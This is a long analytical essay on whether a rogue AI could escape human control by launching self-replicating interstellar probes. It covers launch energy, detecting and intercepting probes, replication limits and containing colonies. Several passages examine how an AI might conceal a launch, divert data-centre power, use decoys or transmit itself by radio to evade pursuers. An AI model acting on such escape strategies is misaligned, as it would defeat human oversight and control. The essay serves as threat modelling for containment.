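Laser sails are the closest thing to a fixed launcher that anyone has seriously tried to develop. Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, aimed to send craft past Alpha Centauri at 20 per cent of *c*. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, each craft would weigh about as much as a paperclip and hang from a sail about four metres wide. A 100-gigawatt laser array on Earth would push the sail for ten minutes, and the sail would have to withstand 40,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity.

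Electricity would be a small part of the cost. Ten minutes of light at 100 gigawatts is about 17 gigawatt-hours, so each launch might use a few million dollars' worth. The lasers would cost far more. The physicist Kelvin Long estimates, according to Scientific American, that they now cost about 100 dollars per watt, or 10 trillion dollars for the array, and that the price would have to fall to between one and five cents per watt. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, James Benford (2026) is more optimistic and thinks a fall of two to three orders of magnitude would bring the whole system down to about 10 billion dollars. The array's size and total power are still about 100,000 times beyond what engineers can achieve now.

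Starshot has been on hold since 2024. Benford, who led its sail team for several years, objects to reports that it was cancelled (*Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, 2026). He says the first phase met its goal of finding credible solutions to the main problems, though most still need to be tested in experiments. He estimates that this phase cost 25 million dollars. Milner had pledged 100 million, but according to Scientific American, most of that money seems never to have arrived. Long expects a launch to be 30 or 40 years away.

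Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, describes a sheet of reflective sail material 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres on each side. A round sail five metres across, the size Benford gives, would have about 5,500 times that area.

The probes people can afford today would be far slower. Boyle (2026), in *Fermi Explorer team plans to launch a probe*, reports that a non-profit group near Seattle is trying to raise 15 million dollars for a craft that would reach Alpha Centauri in 80,000 years. An AI much better at engineering than people might develop a working launcher sooner, but it would still have to build it. A laser of Starshot's power would also be hard to hide and, according to Scientific American, could serve as a weapon.

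As designed, Starshot's craft couldn't deliver a 30-gram seed, because it has no brakes and its whole mass is a small fraction of the seed's. A heavier craft could be launched at a lower speed. Benford says that when designers minimise cost, speed falls with the fourth root of mass, *v* ∝ 1/*m*<sup>1/4</sup>. By that rule, a craft 100 times as heavy as Starshot's, about 100 grams, would travel at 6 per cent of *c* and take about 70 years to reach Alpha Centauri. On paper, 100 grams is enough for the seed and a fusion brake.

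The laser might also be used to slow the probe. Benford mentions a proposal by the physicist Robert Forward in which a reflector sends the beam back to slow the craft, though he describes it for a trip to Mars. To slow a probe at Alpha Centauri, the beam would have to stay on target across more than four light-years, and the launcher would have to keep working for years after the probe had left. A rogue AI that expected to lose control of its launcher couldn't rely on this method.

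### How the cost grows with the seed

The seed's mass is the largest unknown in all these estimates. For a given speed and type of brake, launch energy is proportional to that mass, so a 500-tonne seed needs about 17 million times as much energy as a 30-gram one. The table gives the kinetic energy of one probe as a share of the world's energy supply. It uses Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion exhaust speed and leaves out launcher losses and spares.

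| Mass of the seed | At 10% of *c* | At 50% of *c* | At 80% of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 2 seconds | 4 hours | 1.4 years |
| 1 kg | 78 seconds | 6 days | 45 years |
| 70 kg | 1.5 hours | 1.1 years | 3,200 years |
| 500 tonnes | 1.2 years | 7,800 years | 23 million years |

If the brakes were no better than REPRO's, the figures for 10 per cent of *c* would be about 15 times higher (18 years for the heaviest seed), and those for 50 per cent would be more than two million times higher.

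Whether an AI could meet these energy needs depends heavily on whose energy it can use. With the Dyson swarm and launcher that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it could supply the 7,800 years' worth in less than a tenth of a second. An AI escaping from Earth would have no swarm. If it could make a seed of a kilogram or less, energy would hardly limit it, and its main problems would be the launcher and the brakes. With a seed of hundreds of tonnes, it could make only a slow trip unless it first built an industry in space much larger than the one on Earth. At 10 per cent of *c*, its probe would take 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and anyone who wanted to stop it could use that time to build something faster.

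## Could a probe be caught or overtaken after launch?

How many of those 44 years a pursuer can spend building depends on how fast its own craft will travel. A probe moving at speed *v*<sub>1</sub> reaches a star at distance *D* after a time *D*/*v*<sub>1</sub>. If the pursuer moves at *v*<sub>2</sub> and leaves later by a head start *H*, it arrives *H* + *D*/*v*<sub>2</sub> after the probe's launch. It gets there first only if

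*H* < *D* × (1/*v*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*v*<sub>2</sub>)

The table gives the longest head start for Alpha Centauri, leaving out the time spent speeding up and braking.

| Probe's speed | Pursuer's speed | Longest head start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of *c* | 20% of *c* | 22 years |
| 10% of *c* | 50% of *c* | 35 years |
| 50% of *c* | 99% of *c* | 4.3 years |
| 80% of *c* | 99% of *c* | 1 year |
| 99% of *c* | Speed of light | 16 days |

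The last row gives the limit for any pursuer. If a probe leaves at 99 per cent of *c*, nothing sent more than 16 days later can reach Alpha Centauri before it.

During the head start, the pursuer has to notice the launch, decide what to do, and build and launch a craft. The head start grows in proportion to distance, so the 22 years in the top row would become 5,000 if the probe were bound for a star 1,000 light-years away. A slow probe is therefore easier to overtake on a longer journey, provided that the pursuer can find it and it doesn't stop on the way.

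### Hitting the probe or reaching the star first

A missile would need no brakes or seed, so it could be much lighter than the probe, and therefore faster. By Benford's rule for laser sails, a launcher that sent a 100-gram probe at 6 per cent of *c* could send a 10-gram missile at nearly 11 per cent. Anyone who captured the AI's launcher could fire such a missile up to 32 years after the probe's launch and still hit the probe before it arrived, without inventing a faster launcher.

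The hard part of destroying the probe with a missile would be hitting it. The missile wouldn't need a warhead. If it travelled at 20 per cent of *c* and the probe at 10 per cent, they would collide at a relative speed of about 10 per cent of *c*, and at that speed even a speck of dust can destroy a probe.

A pursuer that wants to hold Alpha Centauri has to stop there, so it needs brakes and a seed. It also needs time to prepare before the probe arrives, which reduces the head start the probe can have and still be beaten there. JordanStone guessed that a young colony would take about 20 years to build a basic Dyson swarm. If the pursuer needed one, the 22 years in the top row would shrink to less than two. A small guard post with telescopes and missiles might be ready much sooner.

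### What gives a launch away

A launch is probably easiest to notice while the probe is gaining speed. Guillochon and Loeb (2026), in *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails with the Roman, Rubin and Euclid*, calculate that pushing a perfectly reflecting sail takes a beam with power *P* = *m* × *a* × *c* / 2, where *m* is the craft's mass, *a* its acceleration and *c* the speed of light. To accelerate a one-tonne craft as strongly as the Earth's gravity would, a laser array 10 to 40 kilometres wide would have to emit 1.5 terawatts, roughly a tenth of the world's energy consumption.

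A seven-kilogram craft would need 10 gigawatts, as much as Stargate, an American data-centre programme, has committed to. A rogue AI might therefore get enough electricity from the data centres it runs on, but people would probably notice if it diverted that much.

Guillochon and Loeb find that about 5 per cent of the light would miss the sail if the array's tiles were out of position by a tenth of a wavelength. For the one-tonne craft, that is 80 gigawatts. An observer in the beam's path could see it from anywhere in the Galaxy, as a flash lasting about a minute. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a beam that matched its sail perfectly would leak nothing. A careful builder might get close, since position errors of a ninetieth of a wavelength would add a leak of only 0.08 per cent.

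The leak travels towards the target star, so people on Earth would usually be in the wrong place to see it. They would be more likely to see the sail itself, which would absorb about a ten-thousandth of the beam and give off 150 megawatts of heat.

An AI could try to hide the launch by using a weaker beam for longer. By the same formula, 150 megawatts would accelerate a 100-gram craft as strongly as the Earth's gravity, and the craft would reach 10 per cent of *c* in about 35 days. By then it would be 300 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. To keep the light on a ten-metre sail at that distance, the laser array would have to be thousands of kilometres across. A coilgun has no beam, but its enormous barrel would be hard to hide.

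Rockets also emit radiation that could reveal a probe. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests looking for X-ray flashes from ships driven by fusion pulses, and for ultraviolet or visible light from fusion-powered ion engines. The detection range depends heavily on the ship's size. Centauri Dreams' *To Detect a Starship* (2012) describes calculations by the engineer Robert Zubrin for million-tonne ships. He found that the Hubble Space Telescope could see the exhaust of a 120,000-terawatt antimatter rocket from about 300 light-years away. Gamma rays would be far harder to detect, since a 10,000-terawatt source one light-year away would send only 7.5 photons a year into a one-square-metre detector.

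### Following a small, cold probe

A probe is hard to see once its engine or beam is off. Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculated the minimum size at which the James Webb Space Telescope could detect the heat of a craft moving at about a tenth of *c*. The minimum is 50 centimetres at the Earth's distance from the Sun, 100 metres at ten times that distance, and 400 metres at 100 times.

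These figures assume an exposure of 10,000 seconds, during which the probe would travel twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It would be 100 Earth-Sun distances away in less than six days. Hoang and Loeb add that most sky surveys discard objects that move too fast, so astronomers would need a special programme to track such a probe.

The pursuer also can't work out the probe's exact path from its launch alone. *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (Hoang and Loeb, 2017) showed that collisions with gas give a fast craft an electric charge, so the magnetic field between the stars pushes it sideways. A one-gram craft travelling at 20 per cent of *c* would be 0.1 to 0.3 times the Earth–Sun distance off course by the time it reached Alpha Centauri. The field's strength along the route is uncertain, so nobody could predict the deflection precisely.

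For a given charge, the deflection is inversely proportional to mass. A 100-gram probe might drift by only about 150,000 kilometres, but that would still leave a huge region to search for something a few centimetres wide. The probe could also dodge by changing its sideways speed. A change of ten metres a second would move it more than 300,000 kilometres in a year.

A missile with its own sensors could correct its aim, as Millidge proposed, but it would have to detect the probe early. If it were closing at 10 per cent of *c* and first detected the probe from 30 million kilometres away, it would have about 1,000 seconds to respond. Correcting an error of 150,000 kilometres in that time would require a sideways speed of 150 kilometres a second, almost nine times Voyager 1's speed. A missile that gained on the probe more slowly would have longer to correct its aim, but it would have to leave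 Earth sooner.

The probe can't easily hide its destination, though, because changing course by one degree at 10 per cent of *c* takes a sideways speed of more than 500 kilometres a second. Anyone who saw which way it left could probably tell which star it was going to, and could wait for it there. That would help a pursuer a great deal, because the probe has to brake as it arrives.

A 30-gram seed using Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket would release about seven megawatts while braking from 10 per cent of *c* over 35 days. Scaling down from Zubrin's antimatter rocket suggests that a telescope like Hubble could see that from at most about 150 times the Earth–Sun distance. This estimate is generous because it assumes that all the energy comes out as visible light. Alpha Centauri is almost 1,900 times as far away, so nobody on Earth would see the probe arrive, but a guard post already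 there might.

The same is true if the probe brakes with a magnetic sail, which heats the gas in front of it and gives off radio waves. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) reports Zubrin's estimate that an antenna six kilometres across could detect a million-tonne ship braking this way from 400 light-years away. Reducing the ship's mass a hundredfold reduces the range tenfold. By that rule, the antenna could detect a 100-gram probe from only about 250 times the Earth–Sun distance, and could detect a ship at Alpha Centauri only if it weighed at least about 120 tonnes. A reader pointed out that the solar wind would block such low-frequency waves near the Earth, so the antenna would have to be in the outer solar system.

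The AI could make all of this harder by sending many probes at once, because defenders would have to stop every one. It could also add decoys with no seed on board. A light decoy would take less energy to launch, but observers could recognise it because the same beam would accelerate it faster. A decoy as heavy as the real probe would be convincing, but would take just as much energy as the probe.

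### Why the first probe sent may not be the first to arrive

Some writers have studied overtaking as a problem for people planning a voyage. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) postulates that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive sooner and with better equipment. Travellers who always believed this would never leave.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap and showed that there is a best time to go. His "wait calculation" assumes that the speed of spacecraft doubles every *h* years. If a trip would take τ<sub>0</sub> years today, a traveller who waits *t* years will arrive

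*t* + τ<sub>0</sub> / 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

years from now. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it shortens the flight by more than a year. That stops being true when the flight takes *h* / ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times. Anyone who leaves after that arrives later than someone who left then.

One of Kennedy's examples, which Centauri Dreams quotes, is a trip to Barnard's Star that would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second. If speed doubles every century, the formula gives a wait of 638 years before launch and a flight of 144 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives Kennedy's own result as a wait of about 635 years and a flight of about 145.

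Speeds have grown much faster than that. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre a second, with Voyager 1 at 17 kilometres a second. Speed doubled 14 times in 211 years, or once every 15 years. At that rate, waiting for a faster probe stops being worthwhile once the trip takes about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, that means a speed of 19.6 per cent of *c*. The threshold rises with distance, to 36 per cent for Sirius and 57 per cent for 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away.

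On this trend, a rogue probe that left at 10 per cent of *c* could be overtaken by a craft launched 15 years later at 20 per cent, which would reach Alpha Centauri about seven years before it. If the probe had left at 20 per cent, later craft would not catch up. Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate greatly change such predictions, and a 200-year average may be a poor guide to a period in which AI does the engineering.

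If speed doubled every two years instead, even the 20 per cent probe could be overtaken. Heller's relativistic version quadruples the craft's kinetic energy every two years, because speed can't keep doubling near *c*. A craft launched four years after the probe would travel at 66 per cent of *c* and arrive 11 years ahead of it. Kennedy thought a leap in technology large enough to justify waiting was unlikely, but a rogue AI that could build an interstellar probe might itself be evidence of such a leap. If the AI waits until its probe can travel close to *c*, however, nobody can later build a much faster pursuer.

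Smith (2022), in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*, asked which probe would reach us first if an alien civilisation kept launching better ones. In one of his models, speed rises by the same amount each century, starting from Voyager 2's 15 kilometres a second. The first probe launched would take 80,000 years to reach a nearby star. The first to arrive would leave about 2,730 years later at 420 kilometres a second and get there 74,440 years before the original. In his other model, speed grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 200 years, and the first probe to arrive leaves after about 1,200 years and travels for 200. In both models, the further away the star is, the more advanced the first probe to arrive will be.

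Smith's conclusion depends on somebody continuing to build and launch probes. If the AI keeps control of Earth's industry, the faster probe will be its own, but if people regain control, they can overtake the AI's early probe. Kennedy wrote in a comment on Centauri Dreams that calculating when to leave may be crucial when competing groups race to colonise a world, because a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last. An AI about to lose its factories can't wait for the best departure date, so it would be more likely to send a slow probe that others could overtake.

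### An AI sent by radio

An AI could avoid pursuit by sending itself as a radio message. With *v*<sub>1</sub> set to the speed of light, the longest head start a pursuer could make up is zero or less, so the pursuer would have to leave no later than the message. But a message can't mine an asteroid to build its own hardware, so the destination would already need a receiver and a computer that will run it.

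*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* considers an AI that sends malicious signals to other civilisations, hoping that one of them will run the program or build what it describes. The essay proposes that people send a warning first, while they still control the transmitters. The AI's message could never overtake it. If the aliens heeded the warning, the AI would have to send ships instead. By the pursuit formula, ships travelling at 90 per cent of *c* would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, about 280,000 years after the warning.

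Readers of the essay doubted that anyone would be listening. One argued that a civilisation would spend only a couple of centuries both able to receive the signal and naive enough to need the warning. Another asked how much equipment it would take to get even a message of that size to a civilisation like ours at Proxima Centauri. At a million bits a second, an AI with ten terabytes of software would need two and a half years to transmit it, and would have to keep control of the transmitter throughout.

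The AI could also send a simple seed that builds an antenna and a computer, and then transmit itself to that receiver. The seed would need less intelligence on board and could be lighter. But it would still be a physical probe that others could catch, and the AI would have to survive at home until the receiver was ready. A receiver would also give people a way to send the seed false instructions.

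### Which launches could be caught

A large, slow ship like REPRO would be the easiest to catch. It travels at 12 per cent of *c*, so a missile at half the speed of light could leave almost 28 years later and still hit it before it reached Alpha Centauri. REPRO's four years of braking would allow the missile to leave about two years later still. With a launch mass of over ten million tonnes and an engine that fires for four years, REPRO could hardly leave unnoticed.

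A pursuer has just as much time to catch a probe of a few hundred grams travelling at 10 per cent of *c*, but the probe may be impossible to find on the way. The pursuer's best chance is to reach the destination first and watch for the probe to brake. That could work against one probe if someone saw which way it went, but it is much less promising against hundreds of probes bound for different stars, because each star would need its own guard.

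If a probe travels at half the speed of light or more, the chance of catching it depends heavily on whether the missile already exists. A missile launched a month after a probe travelling at 50 per cent of *c* would need to travel at only 50.5 per cent of *c* to reach Alpha Centauri first. If people took five years to build the missile, it could not get there first even at the speed of light.

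## Would one arriving seed grow into a spreading colony?

If nobody catches the probe, its seed must build an industry out of rock before it can send out more probes. The faster it builds, the stronger the colony will be when a pursuer arrives. The rogue AI can spread from one star to many only if its machines can keep copying themselves without breaking down or running out of parts.

### Dismantling Mercury in 31 years

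Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how fast automated machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm around the Sun. A seed at another star could do much the same if it found a small planet close in. They make five assumptions:

- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight falling on the collectors reaches the planet as useful energy.
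- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking up and processing rock, or is waste.
- Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
- Half the planet's material is suitable.

A square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about nine gigawatts of sunlight, which leaves 0.3 gigawatts for lifting material off the planet. That can lift 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material is usable, and at 3.92 kilograms per square metre it would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Growth is exponential because each new collector powers the mining of material for more. A second five-year cycle would bring the area to about 450,000 square kilometres, and six cycles would be more than enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong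 and Sandberg's own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet mined in the last four years.

The result doesn't depend much on how productive each cycle is. If a cycle multiplied the area by ten instead of 670, the work would take 17 cycles, or 85 years. The length of a cycle matters more, since six cycles of 50 years would take 300 years.

The calculation leaves out the seed's early growth, though. A square kilometre of these collectors weighs about 3,900 tonnes, and a 30-gram seed would have to double its mass 27 times to match that. This would take about five years at one doubling every 70 days, or 27 years at one doubling a year.

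Waste heat is a more serious problem. If even a tenth of the energy used in the final four years turned into heat at Mercury, each square metre of the planet would have to give off roughly three times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface. Processing the rock in orbit would help, but the final stage would probably still take much longer than four years. The early growth, which matters most to a pursuer, doesn't have this problem. Twenty years after its first square kilometre, a colony growing at this rate would have about 30 million times as much power as humanity uses now.

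### Why Freitas's probe needs 500 years

A pursuer who arrived 20 years after REPRO's seed would find very little, because Freitas allows 500 years for the factory and another 500 for the first new ship.

Armstrong and Sandberg attribute the 500 years mainly to slow fuel collection. Each ship needs 10.1 million tonnes of deuterium and helium-3, so the balloons in the giant planet's atmosphere must gather about 55 tonnes a day for five centuries. Freitas considered collecting the fuel from the solar wind instead, but the scoop would have to be 90 times as wide as the Earth. The rest of the ship weighs 560,000 tonnes, more than 1,200 times as much as the seed. Most of the 500 years is therefore due to the size of the ship, and a colony that used a fixed launcher could avoid most of that work.

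Freitas's factory also builds ships and not more factories, so its output never speeds up. After 10,000 years it would have launched 19 probes.

### Parts the seed cannot make

Both estimates assume that the seed can eventually make everything it needs. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, thinks this is the hardest part of the idea. Miners on Earth use gravity, water and air to concentrate ore, but an asteroid has almost no gravity and no air or flowing water. Furnaces also need heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in furnaces. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this circular dependency in detail.

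His main concern is "closure", the proportion of its own parts that a system can make. He notes that a 1980 NASA study assumed 90 to 96 per cent, with the rest coming from Earth. The missing parts are the hardest to make, such as computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation.

A reader suggested that a factory growing by 1 per cent a day would double every 70 days. Marinko's follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), answers that a factory able to copy only 99 per cent of itself stops when its imported parts run out. The number of copies it can make is its stock of imported parts divided by the amount each copy needs. If each copy of a 500-tonne seed needed 1 per cent of its mass in imported parts, carrying an extra 50 tonnes of them would be enough for ten copies in total.

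A rogue AI's seed would therefore need complete closure to keep spreading, but engineers could use this requirement as a safeguard. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes controlling self-replicating machines on the Moon partly by withholding a few essential materials, including tungsten and selenium. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, accepts that this kind of safeguard wouldn't work on an interstellar probe.

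Readers persuaded Marinko on some points. Carbon is common in space, and magnets can hold molten metal in place without a container, although the metal then loses more heat. One reader with industrial experience thought engineers could solve the furnace problem in a decade or two, but nobody had a good answer for computer chips.

Other readers pointed out that living things already copy themselves completely. Marinko replied that life does this by tolerating errors, losing most of its offspring and taking billions of years, whereas a probe has to build precise machinery within decades. That is a good reason to doubt that the engineering will be easy, but life does show that complete closure is physically possible, and Marinko agrees that physics doesn't forbid a self-replicating probe. An AI much better at engineering than people might solve the problem, but it would have to do so before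 launch.

### Errors that build up in the machinery

Even a seed that can make every part may make them slightly wrong. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) takes this idea from biology. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which also contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome can help make even worse ones. If ribosomes fall below a certain accuracy, the faults grow with each generation until the cell stops working, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, the faults settle at a steady level, as they normally do in living cells.

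Suppose each copy inherits a fraction *a* of its parent's error and adds a new error *b*. If *a* is less than 1, the error settles at *b* / (1 − *a*). For example, if each copy inherits half its parent's error and adds 5 percentage points, the error never exceeds 10 per cent. If each copy inherits all of its parent's error (*a* = 1), the error grows without limit.

Kowald's model describes probes that get steadily worse. After *n* generations, a probe works at a fraction *S*(*n*) = *q*<sup>*n*</sup> of its original quality, and building the next one takes

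*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*<sub>d</sub>)

years, where *S*<sub>d</sub> is the quality at which copying fails and *k* sets the overall pace. Kowald assumes that each copy loses 5 per cent, that copying fails at 10 per cent of the original quality, and that the first copy takes 500 years. Quality falls below the limit after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart and probes travelling at 1 per cent of *c*, expansion covers the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. It never gets past 225.

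The 5 per cent loss is only an illustration, and Kowald accepts that builders could make probes accurate enough to avoid an error catastrophe, but he thinks they wouldn't bother. Greater accuracy means more checks, more rejected parts and slower copying, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would gain little from colonies that took tens of thousands of years to reach. This explanation doesn't fit a rogue AI, which need not die and might value those distant colonies, though an AI in a hurry to escape might still settle for less accurate copying.

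Wiley's argument about error checking covers faults in a probe's instructions, which he proposed protecting with checksums. He also points to ordinary computer memory, where undetected errors are extremely rare even though it leaks charge so quickly that the computer has to renew every bit many times a second. But Kowald's errors come from cutting, welding and assembly, and they can build up without a single bit changing in the probe's computer. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, also think Wiley overstated his comparison between copying probes and dividing cells, because each probe would have many parts that correspond to cells. They agree with him that the risk of mutation wouldn't stop every civilisation from building probes.

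Ellery (2025) answers Kowald more directly in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. He recommends error-correcting codes for the instructions and precise measurement and calibration for the machinery. For example, a machine could check its parts against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. A worn tool would then not pass its whole error on to the next one. Ellery also suggests using a counter to limit the number of generations, but he found in his 2022 paper that such counters can fail. He modelled them on the caps of chromosomes, and cancer cells can keep dividing because they rebuild those caps.

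### Long hops instead of long chains

A colony can also avoid accumulated errors by copying itself fewer times. Kowald's probes travel only to the next star, so a line of them would need 15,000 generations to reach the far side of the Galaxy, about 75,000 light-years from the Sun. Longer flights reduce the number of generations. The table assumes Kowald's 5 per cent loss per copy and varies only the distance between stops.

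| Length of each flight | Generations to the far side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years | 15,000 | Copying fails within 225 light-years |
| 100 light-years | 750 | Copying fails within 4,500 light-years |
| 1,000 light-years | 75 | Copying fails within 45,000 light-years |
| 2,500 light-years | 30 | Probes arrive with 21% of their original quality |
| 25,000 light-years | 3 | Probes arrive with 86% of their original quality |

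Long flights only fill the Galaxy if each colony launches many probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations would then reach nearly every star. If each colony launched 500,000 probes, two generations would provide one for each of the Galaxy's 250 billion stars, whereas launching two per colony would take almost 40 generations.

Launching more probes from the colony would take modest energy if seeds can be very light. A colony with a millionth of a full Dyson swarm could launch 250 billion probes at 10 per cent of *c* in about two days, not counting spares, if each carried a 30-gram seed and fusion brakes. An asteroid some 60 kilometres across could supply the material for the collectors, so the colony wouldn't have to dismantle a planet. With 500-tonne seeds, the same launch would take a complete swarm about a month.

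Dust and ageing also make long flights risky. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that there may be too much dust within the Galaxy to send probes to every other galaxy directly from the Sun, and the same dust would threaten long flights between stars. Marinko points out that engineers have no experience of machines that lasted much beyond 50 years, and that over thousands of years radiation damages materials and atoms migrate through soldered joints. This matters little for a 44-year flight to Alpha Centauri, but at the same speed a flight of 25,000 light-years would take 250,000 years. A colony might therefore do best with flights of intermediate length and good calibration at each stop.

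Nicholson and Forgan simulated the opposite strategy, in which each probe makes one copy at every star and both probes go on to unvisited stars. At roughly Voyager's speed, self-replication cut the time to explore 200,000 stars from about ten billion years to five to ten million. The model assumes that every copy is perfect and that building one takes no extra time, because the probe gathers material on the way. These figures therefore show how quickly doubling would work if nothing went wrong.

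Expansion could also stop because some colonies choose not to continue it. Wiley examined a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis in which each new colony has a one-in-three chance of sending out more. Eventually, the colonies that don't expand surround all those that do. When Wiley let colonies die or occasionally reverse their choice, gaps opened and expansion started again. Probes on long flights could also pass the colonies that don't expand.

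### Accidents and predators

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, doubts that clever design would be enough, because probes would face a long series of dangers just as living species do. He borrows a rule that the biologist Alfred Lotka found in scientific publishing, where many people write one paper and very few write a lot. The proportion of authors with *n* papers is roughly

*f*(*n*) = 0.6 / *n*<sup>2</sup>

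Peacock suggests that the number of species surviving *n* threats may fall in a similar way, and that the same could be true of probes. He says this needs more study and doesn't rule out a probe spreading widely. His evidence comes from fields such as publishing, golf and air combat, so we can't use it to estimate how often a probe would fail.

If the rule did apply with Lotka's figures, about 6 per cent of probes would survive ten or more threats. That could be enough for expansion, since a colony that sent out 100 probes, each with a 6 per cent chance of founding another colony, would have six successors on average. More generally, Ellery says that expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. Sending out more probes also helps. If 1,000 probes each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail would be about 1 in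 23,000, but it would be much higher if they all had the same design fault.

Some probes might also start to consume others, since a finished probe is a convenient source of refined parts. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated this around 500 linked stars. For a single star, with *R* ordinary probes and *P* predators, his equations are

d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *hRP*

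d*P*/d*t* = *gRP* − *mP*

Here *b* is the rate at which ordinary probes multiply, *K* is the largest number of them the star can support, and *h* is the rate at which predators destroy them. Predators multiply at a rate *g* by eating ordinary probes and die at a rate *m*. Their numbers stop changing when the number of ordinary probes, *R*, equals *m*/*g*. In one of Forgan's examples, this happens at 1,000 ordinary probes around a star that could support 20,000, so predators keep the population 95 per cent below the star's limit but don't eliminate it. Across the whole network, numbers sometimes rose and fell in cycles, but large populations survived.

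Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think Forgan made the predators too dependent on their prey. Unlike a fox without rabbits, a predatory probe without prey could survive by mining asteroids. When Chen and colleagues added mining to the equations, the predators wiped out the original probes and then multiplied almost as fast as the originals would have. This would defeat a rogue AI that cared about its original goal, but people would still lose the stars to the predators.

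Wiley adds that predators would struggle to catch probes that are always moving outwards. Predators that appeared on one side of the expansion could leave an unvisited "shadow" beyond them, but probes heading the other way would continue. Predators would have to appear independently on every side to contain the whole expansion.

### What the absence of alien probes shows

Kowald and Forgan both tried to explain why no alien probe seems to have reached the solar system. If probes could spread easily, their absence might suggest that something always stops them. The strength of this evidence depends on how many civilisations have had the chance to send one.

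Suppose someone starts by giving a 50 per cent chance that self-replicating probes can spread across the Galaxy. If they can't, we would expect to find none in the solar system. If they can, but there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody had sent any here, seeing none lowers the estimate only slightly, to 47 per cent. If that chance was only 10 per cent, because the Galaxy had produced many civilisations, the estimate falls to 9 per cent.

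Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Wiley estimated that between 100 and 100 billion alien probes should be in the solar system now, but even his lowest figure depends on there being 100,000 technological societies, counting colonies. If humanity is the first, the expected number is zero. In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (2022), Ashworth disputes the claim that probes must fail after a certain number of generations, and concludes that they could spread freely across the Galaxy, given favourable initial conditions. In his view, their absence here is only weak evidence about how common industrial civilisations are, and doesn't rule out there being one or a very few such civilisations.

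Kowald notes that NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of a probe at Vesta or Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt. But Ellery thinks traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual mixtures of isotopes left by nuclear reactors.

The absence of alien probes is also weak evidence against an expansion that stops early. Even if Kowald's figures were right, a rogue AI's probes could spread more than 200 light-years before copying failed. At his spacing of five light-years, that region would contain about 380,000 stars. Alien expansions of the same size could have happened many times elsewhere in the Galaxy without any probe coming near the Sun.

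## Could a later expansion dislodge an established colony?

If a rogue AI's colony keeps growing, anyone who wants its stars back must either take them by force or find a way to contain it. In November 2025, Millidge analysed, weapon by weapon, a war between two civilisations that occupy the whole of the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart. He assumes that they are equally strong, that their technology has reached the limits of known physics, and that the defender has had time to prepare. He expects the attacker to need far more resources than the defender, and Wiblin's 2026 retelling follows the same reasoning. Millidge says he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details, so some of his figures need checking before anyone applies the result to a colony around one star.

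### Lasers

A laser attack comes without warning, since nothing travels faster than light. In Millidge's scenario, collectors around billions of stars power the lasers, and the attacker times them so that their light arrives together. The beams deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres across. By his figures, that would blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond (he mistakenly writes ten microseconds).

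Light spreads out as it travels, however carefully anyone focuses it. If a laser array has width *D* and uses light of wavelength λ, its spot at distance *L* has a radius of about

*r* = 1.22 × λ*L* / *D*

Millidge thinks an array thousands of kilometres wide could hit a small target in another galaxy. At that distance, an array 3,000 kilometres wide using one-micron infrared light would make a spot with a radius of 9.6 million kilometres, about 14 times the Sun's. Shrinking the spot to a radius of 300 kilometres would require an array about 96 million kilometres wide, nearly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

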